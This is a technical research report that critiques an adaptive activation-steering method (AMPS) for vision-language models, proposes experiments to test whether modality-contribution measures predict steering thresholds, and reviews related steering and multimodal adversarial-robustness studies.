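Huang and colleagues don't report the values of *α* and *β*. They also don't describe a separate test set, and they write that they trained the network on all the samples they collected. If those samples include the test inputs, the network may partly be reproducing memorized training vectors, which would make the results too high both with and without scaling. Parekh and colleagues kept 20 per cent of their inputs for testing.

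### Results with and without scaling

The tests use the conflict inputs in MC². The table gives rates of following in per cent. "Unscaled" is Parekh and colleagues' network, trained on the plain difference *h*ᵛ − *h*ᵗ.

| Model | Toward image: unsteered / unscaled / AMPS | Gain from scaling | Toward text: unsteered / unscaled / AMPS | Gain from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.2 / 16.05 / 22.35 | 6.3 | 82.85 / 84.05 / 85.75 | 1.7 |
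| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.7 / 19.5 / 49.65 | 30.15 | 85.2 / 89.1 / 89.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.55 / 39.1 / 46.6 | 7.5 | 66.45 / 72.45 / 79.35 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 / 54.0 / 73.0 | 19.0 | 57.6 / 78.7 / 80.2 | 1.5 |

AMPS steers models toward the image better than the unscaled network does in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task, sometimes by a large margin. On counting questions, for example, LLaVA-1.5-13B follows the image in 2.4 per cent of cases without steering, 6.8 per cent with the unscaled network and 49.2 per cent with AMPS.

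When steering toward the text, AMPS is ahead in 24 of the 32 combinations, but three of the four average gains are below 2 points. With 2,000 inputs, a gain of 0.4 points is well within sampling error. The LLaVA models have little room to improve because they already follow the text on over 80 per cent of inputs, but this doesn't explain every result. On object questions, the unscaled network raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-following rate from 62.8 to 78.0 per cent, while AMPS raised it to only 65.2 per cent.

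These figures don't distinguish inputs that resisted steering from inputs whose output broke. If a broken output never counts as following, the rates set an upper limit on the share of outputs that broke. For steering toward the image, that limit is 27 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 50 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-13B. These limits are too high to show that AMPS avoids breaking outputs.

### Failures across strengths

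Huang and colleagues test for failures in a separate experiment, comparing AMPS with the unscaled network at strengths from 10 to 100 while steering toward the image. They report that AMPS shifts preference more over a wider range of strengths and reduces the collapse that strong steering causes on sensitive inputs. They don't name the model, but the plot's image-following axis is marked from 30 to 50 per cent. This fits the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but not the 7-billion-parameter one, which reaches 73 per cent.

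Generation failures were uncommon for both methods, even at the highest strengths, since the scale for failures is marked only up to 6 per cent. If the other models failed as rarely, preventing failures could account for only a small part of gains of 19 and 30 points. Most of the gain would have to come from inputs where the unscaled network left the output intact but didn't change the answer. Those inputs were steered too little, and a larger constant strength might have fixed that.

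The scale of the strengths is also unexplained. Parekh and colleagues saw replies deteriorate at a strength of 3, yet this experiment runs to 100 with few failures. Either the vectors here are much shorter or the plotted strength isn't *α*. Either way, we can't tell from the experiment where the table's results fall on the curve.

### The comparison with older methods

The paper's first results table, where AMPS looks stronger still against prompts and a fixed steering vector, may compare results from different models. For steering toward the image, it lists rates of 15.3 per cent without steering, 48.1 per cent with the fixed vector and 73.0 per cent with AMPS. The first two figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for Qwen2-VL-7B, whereas AMPS runs on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues report 52.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any steering, so by their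 scoring it already followed the image more often than the older model did with steering.

The half of that table about steering toward text uses the right model, but its baselines don't match the rest of the paper. It lists an unsteered text-following rate of 35.4 per cent, which also comes from Zhang and colleagues, while Huang and colleagues measured 57.6 themselves. AMPS scores 76.2 per cent in this table and 80.2 in the later one. The tasks are also in the wrong order, so the 85.6 per cent that AMPS appears to reach on sentiment questions when steered toward the image is its result for colour. The later table lists 52.8 for sentiment. Therefore, only the comparison with the unscaled network can show what scaling adds.

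### The average input gets twice the vector

The rest of this section is this report's own interpretation of the published formulas and figures, not a finding by Huang and colleagues.

Putting the two formulas together, the network learns to predict *h*ᵛ − *h*ᵗ multiplied by

2 + *β*(*r* − *r̄*)/*r̄*

For an input with an average ratio, the fraction is zero and the multiplier is 2. With *β* = 1 and an anchor of 0.40, a ratio of 0.30 gives a multiplier of 1.75 and a ratio of 0.50 gives 2.25. The unscaled network always has a multiplier of 1. At the same *α*, AMPS therefore steers about twice as hard on average as the unscaled network, and the adjustment for each input is small by comparison.

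One of the two added 1s may be a misprint. Without it, the multipliers would be 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the comparison with the unscaled network would be fair. Huang and colleagues could settle this by reporting the average vector length in both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of changing steering strength by the same factor for every input. They multiplied their fixed steering vector by a series of factors and ran each on all of MC². The table shows how often, in per cent, the output followed the modality they steered toward.

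| Factor | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, toward text | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, toward image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.75 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 57.1 |
| 1.25 | 72.3 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 | 76.0 | 32.6 |
| 1.75 | 70.7 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 3.9 |
| 2.25 | 15.2 | 0.1 |

For the Qwen model, doubling the factor from 0.75 to 1.5 adds 22.8 points, while doubling it from 1 to 2 takes away 17.8. Depending on the starting factor, doubling can therefore produce a severe loss or a gain as large as the one AMPS achieves when steering toward the image on the same model. At a factor of 1.5, the fixed vector reaches 76.0 per cent, practically the same as the 76.2 for AMPS in the first results table. That table compares AMPS with the fixed vector at a factor of 1, where the fixed vector reaches 63.6.

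The results on LLaVA-1.5-13B look like the early part of such a curve. The unscaled network moved the image-following rate by only 6.8 points, so it was probably below its best strength, and stronger steering in the same direction could move the rate much further. This is a guess, because no one has published the curve for that model.

Huang and colleagues' experiment across strengths provides some evidence against this explanation. If AMPS only doubled the vector, its results at strengths of 20 and 40 would match the unscaled network's at 40 and 80, and its output would start to break down at half the strength. Instead, they report a wider useful range and a milder collapse. If the vectors really are twice as long, something other than their length must be keeping the output from breaking down as early or as badly.

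But that evidence covers one direction and apparently one model, and the gains are much smaller than those on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. For those two models, the relevant comparison is between the unscaled network and AMPS, each at its own best strength, but the published tables give only one result for each.

### Which inputs the rule spares

With *β* = 1, the rule never steers an input less than the unscaled network would at the same *α*. The multiplier simplifies to 1 + *r*/*r̄*, which can't fall below 1 because a ratio is never negative. Huang and colleagues say the rule reduces steering for sensitive inputs, but at this setting the reduction is only relative to an average input, whose steering is doubled. The multiplier falls below 1 only if *β* is greater than 1 and the ratio is unusually low. With *β* = 2, for example, the ratio has to be less than half the anchor.

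When *β* is positive, the inputs with the lowest image ratios are steered least. This is appropriate only if those inputs break most easily, and no published failure rates show that they do. The grouped curves in the 100-input test are for steering toward text, and inputs that break easily under that steering may not do so when steered toward the image.

Huang and colleagues also describe the rule as a response to how severe the model's preference is, which would call for a stronger push where the model relies more heavily on the wrong modality. The rule does this when steering toward the text, provided it reverses the vector and keeps the multiplier. An input with an image ratio of 0.50 gets 2.25 times the vector, and one with 0.30 gets 1.75 times. The multipliers are the same when steering toward the image, so the input with a ratio of 0.30 gets the smaller push even though it depends more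 on the text. A negative *β* would correct this, but the inputs that depend most on the text would then get the strongest push, and if they are also the sensitive ones, they would be more likely to break.

The ratio of the two scores is an odd measure of sensitivity because it leaves out their total. If sensitivity to noise helps predict sensitivity to steering, the sum of the scores should be more informative than their ratio, after adjusting for the model's confidence.

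*Beyond Modality Preference* instead increases steering strength as the model's image-only and text-only outputs disagree more, although Huang and colleagues found that inputs with high conflict break more easily.

### How much of the ratio the network can learn

Training on squared error is another obstacle, because the network learns to predict the average target among inputs with similar activations. This averages out any part of the ratio that can't be inferred from the activation, including the random error from using three draws of noise. The factor of 2 is easy to learn because it is the same for every input.

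Suppose ratios within a task have a standard deviation of 0.10 around an anchor of 0.40. With *β* = 1, the intended multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the activation accounts for a quarter of the variance in the ratios, the multipliers the network applies have a standard deviation of about 0.125, so roughly two thirds of inputs would get between 1.88 and 2.13 times the vector. In Zhang and colleagues' table, differences of that size change the following rate by a few points on the flat part of the curve and by perhaps 10 to 15 on the steep part near a factor of 2. The adjustment could therefore matter near the point where outputs break, but would probably make little difference elsewhere.

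Huang and colleagues could check this without new steering runs. They could divide the length of each predicted vector by the length of the plain difference *h*ᵛ − *h*ᵗ and see whether the result rises with the measured ratio on inputs the network wasn't trained on. If it doesn't, the ratio doesn't influence the strength, even if the steering results are good.

### The missing controls

The paper's ablation compares no steering, the unscaled network and AMPS on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and it repeats the figures from the main results. It can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the extra strength, because AMPS introduces both at once.

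Two controls would separate them. The first is to train the network with a multiplier of 2 for every input. If this network performs as well as AMPS, the ratio isn't needed. The second is to keep the multipliers that the ratios produce but shuffle them among the inputs of each task. This leaves the average strength and its spread unchanged, so any advantage of AMPS over the shuffled version would have to come from the link between each input and its own ratio. Neither control needs much computing, since a network of this kind trains in about a minute.

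Comparing against a random direction of the same length, as Parekh and colleagues did, is especially important when steering toward the image. In Huang and colleagues' results for unsteered models, the image- and text-following rates add up to between 97 and 100 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the total is 99.6 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' results, which exclude inputs where the answer changes with the order of the options. Huang and colleagues probably didn't apply this test. If so, an input on which steering only makes the model choose at random between the two options counts as following the image half the time.

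Scrambling a model that strongly favours text looks like successful steering toward the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B follows the image on 12.7 per cent of inputs, and making it choose at random on a fifth of inputs would raise that to about 20 per cent, slightly more than the unscaled network achieved. Scrambling can't explain all of the AMPS result for this model, which reaches 78.8 per cent on sport questions, or the 73.0 per cent average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When steering toward the text, scrambling would mostly lower the rate at which models follow the text. That fits the much smaller gains in that direction for three of the models, but not for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where scaling adds about 7 points in both directions.

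## Testing whether a measure predicts steering response

The AMPS results can't show whether the contribution ratio predicts how an input responds to steering, because longer steering vectors could explain the gains. To test this more directly, an experimenter would leave out the scaling rule and compute the ratio, or any other measure, for each input before steering. They would then steer the model on that input at many strengths and check whether the measure predicted the outcome.

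### Two thresholds for each input

The test uses a set of conflict inputs and a steering vector toward the image. It excludes inputs on which the model already follows the image, then steers each remaining input at increasing strengths. The *shift threshold* is the lowest strength at which the answer changes to the one the image supports, and the *break threshold* is the lowest strength that causes a generation failure. The gap between them is the usable range. The four inputs below are invented.

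| Input | Shift threshold | Break threshold | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| D | not reached | 1.1 | none |

A strength of 0.8 works for A and C but leaves B unchanged, while 1.3 works for A and B but breaks C. No single strength works for all three, and none works for D. If a measure predicted both thresholds, an engineer could use 1.5 for B and 0.7 for C, and leave D unsteered.

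An answer can change at one steering strength and change back at the next, so a shift should count only if it persists at the next strength and under both orders of the answer options. The experimenter should also repeat the sweep with a random vector of the same length. If the measure predicts the strength at which the random vector shifts the answer equally well, it indicates how easily any disturbance changes the output, not how the input responds to steering between image and text.

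Such a test also requires judging thousands of outputs. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to sort steered text into the same three outcomes: too little effect, success and breakdown. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Scoring the predictions

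At a fixed steering strength, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) shows how well a measure ranks inputs whose outputs break above those whose outputs stay intact. It is the fraction of pairs of one broken and one intact output in which the measure assigns the higher risk to the broken one, with ties counting as half. For example, if 4 outputs break and 6 stay intact, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. If the measure assigns the higher risk to the broken output in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. A useless measure scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

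Ten inputs are far too few to test whether a measure predicts steering response. There are 210 ways to choose which 4 of 10 ranked inputs produce broken outputs, and 27 of them give a score of 0.75 or higher, so a useless measure would score this well 13 per cent of the time. With 100 broken outputs among 2,000, the 95 per cent interval around a score of 0.75 is roughly 0.69 to 0.81.

The same pairwise method works for the thresholds. B has a higher shift threshold than A, so a good measure should predict more resistance for B. Input D broke at 1.1 without shifting, so its shift threshold is above 1.1. It therefore ranks above A and C, but its order relative to B is unknown, so the pair B and D has to be left out.

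Held-out inputs should come from photos not used to fit the predictor. Holding out whole tasks is a harder test, for example by fitting on seven of the eight MC² tasks and testing on the last. If the same tasks appear in both sets, a predictor could score well by recognising that a question is about sentiment, a task on which models seldom follow the image. Computing the AUROC within each task and then averaging also avoids this problem.

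AUROC can miss a real relationship if the outcome is best at middle values of the measure. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, set steering strength from the similarity between a prompt and a steering vector, and found that steering worked best at moderate similarity. A plot of thresholds against the measure would show such a pattern.

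### Why thresholds should differ

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which each context has one vector and a matrix turns that vector into logits. Adding *α* times the steering vector then adds *αM* to each token's logit, where *M* measures how much more common the token is in contexts with the target concept than in those without it. The token's probability changes with *α* according to

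d log *p* / d*α* = *M* − (average *M* over all tokens, weighted by probability)

A token therefore gains probability only while its *M* is above the average. Stronger steering moves probability to tokens with high *M*, which raises the average, so the probability of most tokens rises and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest *M* keep gaining probability.

To apply this to the umbrella in an original example, suppose "red" starts at 0.60 with *M* = 0, "blue" at 0.35 with *M* = 1, and a punctuation mark at 0.05 with *M* = 2. Including punctuation is realistic because Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it sometimes dominated and led to degenerate output.

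| Strength | "red" | "blue" | punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

"Blue" overtakes "red" at a strength of 0.54, and punctuation overtakes "blue" at 1.95, so the usable range runs from 0.54 to 1.95. On a second input, suppose the starting probability of "red" is higher, at 0.90, with "blue" and punctuation at 0.05 each. Punctuation then overtakes "red" at 1.45, and the probability of "blue" never exceeds 0.11, so the vector that works on the first input has no usable strength on the second. The inputs differ only in their starting probabilities, which a single unsteered run provides.

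The theory also predicts that at strengths near zero, the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. At very high strengths, a real transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt, because the steering vector makes up nearly all of the activation by the time the last step rescales it to a standard size. Every photo and caption would get the same output, so no property of an individual input could predict it.

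Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven real language models and observed the rise and fall, the loss curve and the levelling-off. Their proof for the simplified model assumes that each context contains only one concept, which can't be true of a conflict input. They recommend finding the highest steering strength that doesn't cause obvious degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept without reducing quality beyond a set limit. They leave a rule for choosing the strength for individual prompts to future work.

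### Simpler predictors to beat

The strongest rival to a contribution measure is probably the *unsteered margin*, the lead in logits of the model's current answer over the answer that steering should produce. If steering reduces this lead by a constant amount per unit of strength, then

shift threshold = margin / reduction per unit of strength

If steering reduces the margin by 2 logits per unit of steering strength, a margin of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 4 gives a threshold of 2. A contribution measure can improve on this prediction only if it helps predict the rate of reduction, departures from a straight line, or the break threshold. Computing the margin requires two candidate answers, which can come from running the model on the image alone and on the text alone.

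Output entropy takes almost as little compute. If the model could give only two answers, entropy would carry the same information as the size of the margin, but it also reflects the probability of other tokens, such as the punctuation mark in the example. The raw contribution score depends on the model's confidence, so it could predict thresholds only because it is a proxy for entropy.

A third rival predictor is how much the image-only and text-only outputs disagree. Measuring this takes two extra runs, which also supply the entropies for relative uncertainty. Token count is another rival, and it takes no runs. If the steering vector is added at every position, a longer input receives more copies of it. Gradient-based contribution scores also vary with the number of tokens, so a measure could appear to predict breakdown only because both depend on length.

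To compare them fairly, the experimenter would fit one predictor on the four alternatives and another on the same four plus the contribution measure, then score both on the same held-out inputs. If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.81 and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, there is no good reason to compute the measure. Resampling whole photos gives a suitable interval, because two questions about the same photo are not independent.

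### Setting strength by disagreement

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan and colleagues already use disagreement to set steering strength. They run the model on the image alone and on the text alone, take the 50 highest-scoring tokens from each run, and compare the logits over the combined set. The cosine similarity *s* of the two lists of logits is 1 if they are proportional and lower if the modalities favour different tokens. The strength is

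*α* = 50 / (1 + exp[(*s* − 0.801) / 0.05])

This gives 44 at a similarity of 0.70, 25 at 0.801 and 6 at 0.90. The threshold of 0.801 comes from 200 conflicting inputs in MC², each paired with a version whose text a language model had rewritten to agree with the photo. This threshold correctly classified 83 per cent of the conflicting inputs and 74 per cent of the agreeing ones, and the AUROC was 0.85. A different sample of 200 gave a threshold of 0.806 and slightly lower accuracy.

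That AUROC measures how well conflict is detected, not how well steering response is predicted. Two inputs can conflict equally but have margins of 1 logit and 6 logits. Low similarity can also occur without conflict, for instance when the text doesn't mention what the question asks about and the model guesses in the text-only run.

The rule is most useful when conflicts are rare, because discarding one modality then wastes information. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5 per cent of questions correctly when image and text agreed, 47.25 per cent when they conflicted, and 85.4 per cent from the image alone. Without steering, using both inputs is therefore more accurate than using the image alone as long as fewer than about 19 per cent of inputs conflict. Pan and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 100 per cent. They report that adaptive steering kept most of the benefit of combining image and text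 on agreeing inputs, and that its accuracy held up as conflicts became common, while the unsteered model's accuracy fell sharply.

The steering strengths here are offsets to attention scores, so they aren't comparable with multiples of a steering vector. At a similarity of 0.90, the offset of 6 still multiplies the attention ratio between image and text tokens by nearly 200,000 in the top head. The rule therefore steers agreeing inputs more strongly than it appears to, although this should do little harm when both sources support the same answer. Even an infinite offset only hides one modality from the selected heads, whereas a large enough steering vector replaces the whole activation. This may be why stronger steering works here for high-conflict inputs, even though Huang and colleagues found that a steering vector breaks the model's output more easily on such inputs.

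### What text-only models show

Researchers have studied variation between inputs much more thoroughly in text-only models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a line to the target answer's lead in logits against steering strength and used the slope as the input's *steerability*. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, which means that steering moved the model away from the target answer.

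In some datasets, whether the target answer was labelled A or B explained much of this variation, even though the data used to build the steering vector contained equal numbers of each. The preferred label differed between datasets. A test on conflict inputs should therefore also compare the measure with option order as a predictor. Two inputs with the same slope can need very different steering strengths if their margins differ, so the slope alone does not give the threshold.

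An input that resists steering at one layer may respond at another. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026, *Where to Steer*) found that choosing the best layer for each input in hindsight raised steerability by 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 86 per cent in Qwen-1.5-14B, compared with using one fixed layer. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Thresholds measured at layer 14 might therefore be of little use in predicting how the same input responds at layer 22.

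Gadgil and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the layer from an embedding of the prompt, before any steering. With a fixed steering vector, average steerability on test inputs rose by 19 per cent in the Llama model and 12 per cent in the Qwen model. The share of inputs that moved in the intended direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. The prompt alone therefore contains some information about steering response, but the gains are far smaller than those from choosing the layer in hindsight.

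Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, show why such a result should be compared with those of simpler methods. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models on yes/no questions about personality traits, choosing three layers for each input. They separately analysed inputs where the unsteered model already gave the target answer a probability of at least 0.99, since these had almost no room to improve. On the remaining inputs, their predictor achieved 93 per cent of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama and 66 per cent in Aya.

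They compared the detailed predictor with a much cruder method, which predicts whether the target answer is "yes" or "no" and uses one fixed set of layers for each. When they chose the fixed sets by trying every combination of three layers, the detailed predictor outperformed the cruder method in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. Most of the benefit came from identifying which answer to steer toward. A contribution measure could look useful for a similar reason if it merely reflects which answer the model gives.

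Other methods vary the strength rather than the layer. In Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a simple classifier at each layer estimates how much a token's activation resembles those from toxic text. Its output *g*, between 0 and 1, blends the original activation with the steered one:

*h* ← (1 − *g*)*h* + *g* × steered *h*

The classifiers were trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The table gives toxicity scores, in per cent, for a standard steering vector. Each score is for the steering strength that lowers toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering accuracy on a knowledge test by more than 3 per cent. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

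| Model | Unsteered | Same strength for every token | Scaled for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

Scaling the steering for each token helped in all three models. But the classifier estimates only whether a token needs steering. For image and text, the unsteered margin already shows whether an answer needs to change. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues didn't try to predict the break threshold, which is harder.

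### Predicting the outcome directly

Fan and colleagues' dataset comes closest to the test proposed here. It contains 1.4 million steered outputs, from 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and two ways of building the steering vector. Success rates were low, at 11 to 23 per cent across all strengths. The strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, but less between prompts.

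That is discouraging for measures of individual inputs. Steering between image and text uses a single concept, so the larger source of variation, differences between concepts, is absent and only differences between inputs remain. Predictors that work on whole datasets or concepts don't help, because they can't rank two conflict inputs that receive the same vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that datasets are easier to steer when their activation differences point in similar directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts the effect for families of concepts from how well they align with the model's output.

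To predict the outcome of steering, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the unsteered model on the same tokens, and compared the activations at several layers. For steering vectors made from average activation differences, a classifier trained on these comparisons reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on concepts it had seen and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 weighs the three outcomes equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. The classifier identified 87 to 93 per cent of breakdowns, but misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successes as too little steering.

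The prediction task in this experiment is easier than predicting thresholds in advance, for two reasons. The classifier uses the effect of steering on the first tokens, which requires a short steered run at every strength. It also uses the strength itself, which is informative because weak steering usually does too little and strong steering usually breaks the output. Even so, using the predictions to decide which strengths to try first found about 98 per cent of the successes that a full search found, with about 11 per cent of the generated tokens.

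The direction in which steering moved the activations predicted the outcome better than how far it moved them. The contribution ratio doesn't measure direction, so it may be missing the most useful information. The angle between the steering vector and the gradient of the margin would be a plausible addition. It can be computed before steering and estimates how fast a small push would reduce the margin.

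### Error in the measure itself

A noisy measure can fail the test even if the quantity behind it predicts steering well. The remedy begins with measuring each input twice, with separate noise draws, and correlating the two sets of scores within each task. If this correlation, the *reliability*, is *ρ* for single draws, the reliability of an average over *k* draws is

*kρ* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* = 0.25, three draws give a reliability of 0.50 and twelve give 0.80. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.50 with the shift threshold would be measured as about 0.35 with three draws and 0.45 with twelve. Nobody has published the reliability of the contribution ratio within a task, so these figures are only illustrative. At the speed Huang and colleagues report for three draws, twelve would take about 5 seconds per input on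 the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, or under three hours for 2,000 inputs.

Plotting the AUROC against the number of draws would show whether noise is the problem. If the AUROC rises from 0.58 with three draws to 0.68 with twelve, the measure was too noisy. If it stays near 0.50, more draws won't help. They also can't correct a systematic error, such as unequal noise scales for image and text.

Token-level Shapley values have a similar problem, because their error comes from sampling coalitions. Halving that error takes about four times as many coalitions. The bias from taking absolute values also depends on the number of pieces and coalitions, so two inputs of different lengths could get different shares from sampling error alone. Those shares might then predict steering response only because they vary with input length. Whole-modality Shapley values avoid this because they need no sampling.

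*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* describes how to put an interval around each modality's Shapley value on a new input. The procedure splits labelled data in half and uses the first half to train a separate predictor for every subset of modalities. For each example in the second half, it computes Shapley values from how much each modality reduces the prediction error. It then fits a low and a high quantile of these values as functions of the input's features, which form the interval for a new input.

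With a 90 per cent target, the interval should contain the value for about 90 per cent of new inputs, including within groups of similar inputs. The guarantee is weaker when the quantile functions have to be smoothed, and it assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data or differ from it in specific ways. A task that the calibration data doesn't cover could break this assumption. The experiments used synthetic data, handwritten digits cut into nine patches, and brain measurements from 557 people in an Alzheimer's study. Nine patches have 512 subsets, and each subset has its own network. Training that many vision-language models would be impractical, but masking the inputs of one model could replace the retraining.

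These intervals are mainly useful when the input can't be measured directly. The Shapley value of a new example is unknown because its correct label is unknown, but the probability of the model's own answer can be computed without a label. For the contribution ratio, repeated draws on the same input give a simpler interval. The conformal method would suit a network like the one in AMPS, which must infer contribution from an activation. If the interval was wide, the engineer would fall back on a default strength.

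### Which parts exist

In text-only models, Fan and colleagues recorded outcomes across steering strengths and tested predictions on new concepts. Nelwan and Wicaksono excluded inputs whose outputs had no room to change and compared their predictor with a simple alternative. For image and text, Zhang and colleagues averaged following rates at each strength over inputs. Huang and colleagues tested 100 inputs but did not measure thresholds, test held-out predictions or make comparisons with the margin or entropy. None of these experiments tests whether adding a contribution measure to the simpler predictors improves predictions of both thresholds.

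The test requires a manageable amount of computing. Steering the 2,000 MC² inputs in both directions, at 15 strengths and with both orders of the options, would take 120,000 runs. These would take about 13 hours at the 0.40 seconds per steered request that Huang and colleagues measured on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Repeating them with a random vector as a control would bring the total to about 27 hours.

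## Whether contribution predicts adversarial vulnerability

The modality that contributes most to a model's answer is not necessarily the easiest one to attack. Even if an answer rests mainly on the photo, altering the caption may change it more easily. A contribution measure therefore may not show defenders which part of each input most needs protection. Contribution reflects how much evidence a modality supplies, while vulnerability also depends on how quickly a small change can shift that evidence. In a simple kind of model, we can write the two separately.

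### A guaranteed safe distance

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a classifier with a separate encoder for each of two modalities. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and one linear layer converts both vectors into a score for every class. The lead of the correct class over its closest rival is

lead = *c*₁*ζ*₁ + *c*₂*ζ*₂ + *β*

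where the margin *ζ* is how far a modality's vector lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes, *c* is the weight that the linear layer gives that modality, and *β* is a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

The encoder's sensitivity *τ*, known as its Lipschitz constant, is the most that *ζ* can change per unit of change in the input. Moving the first modality's input by a distance *d* therefore lowers the lead by at most *c*₁*τ*₁*d*. The answer can't change until the lead reaches zero, so

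smallest change to modality 1 that alters the answer ≥ (*c*₁*ζ*₁ + *c*₂*ζ*₂ + *β*) / (*c*₁*τ*₁)

The bound for the second modality has the same numerator, with *c*₂*τ*₂ below it.

Yang and colleagues use this to explain why attacks on a preferred modality often work so well. Training gives that modality a large weight, which amplifies changes to it, and leaves the other modality with a small margin. If the preferred modality also has a sensitive encoder, attacking it alone may be enough. The argument depends on the encoder being sensitive. A large weight raises both a modality's contribution and its vulnerability, while a large margin raises only its contribution.

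The following original example has no constant term.

| | Modality 1 | Modality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight *c* | 2 | 3 |
| Margin *ζ* | 1.5 | 1 |
| Part of the lead, *cζ* | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity *τ* | 3 | 0.5 |
| Fastest fall in the lead, *cτ* | 6 | 1.5 |
| Guaranteed safe distance | 1 | 4 |

Each modality supplies half of the total lead of 6, yet the guaranteed distance is 1 for modality 1 and 4 for modality 2. If someone changes both at once, the guaranteed distance is 6 / √(6² + 1.5²) = 0.97, slightly less than for modality 1 alone. The modality that contributes more can also be the safer one. If modality 1 supplied 5 of the 6 and could lower the lead by at most 1 per unit of change, while modality 2 supplied 1 and could lower it by at most 3, the guaranteed distances would be 6 and 2.

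A measure that removes a modality's evidence would rate the two modalities in the table as equal. A measure of local sensitivity such as the MCR would put the first modality's contribution at about 94 per cent, if the encoders are at their most sensitive at this input. Local sensitivity is a better guide to which modality is easier to attack, but the ratio doesn't show how easy the attack is. If the lead were 0.6 instead of 6, the ratio would be the same, but both safe distances would be a tenth as large.

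The fourfold difference also depends on the units. If the second modality's input were stored as numbers a tenth as large, with the encoder adjusted to give the same output, its sensitivity would rise to 5 and its safe distance would fall to 0.4. It would then look like the easier target, even though the model's behaviour and each modality's contribution would be unchanged.

Both distances are also only lower bounds. An encoder may be far less sensitive near a particular input than its Lipschitz constant allows, so the smallest successful changes in the example could be 5 for the first modality and 4.5 for the second.

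### Sound, pictures and recipes

Yang and colleagues tested their account on Kinetics-Sounds, about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 kinds of human action. They removed the picture or the sound, and separately attacked each with changes of the same Euclidean length. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Training method | Picture removed | Sound removed | Picture attacked | Sound attacked |
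|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 16.3 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 53.3 |
| Gradient Blending, an older balancing method | 22.1 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 19.8 | 16.7 | 7.6 | 43.1 |
| The same method with adversarial training | 21.5 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 29.8 |

With ordinary training, sound contributes more and is much easier to attack, as the initial claim predicts. Attacking the sound lowers accuracy to 11.0 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent when the sound is missing. Unlike missing sound, altered sound can point to a wrong class.

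The last two rows are evidence against the claim. Yang and colleagues' method enlarges the weaker modality's margin and then adjusts the weights. After this training, removing the picture lowers accuracy more than removing the sound does, but attacking the sound still does several times as much damage as attacking the picture. Reducing the preference for sound narrowed this gap without reversing it. Much of the vulnerability therefore probably comes from the sound encoder's sensitivity. Some may also come from the attack sizes, because a change to a soundtrack isn't necessarily comparable with a change of the same numerical size to a picture.

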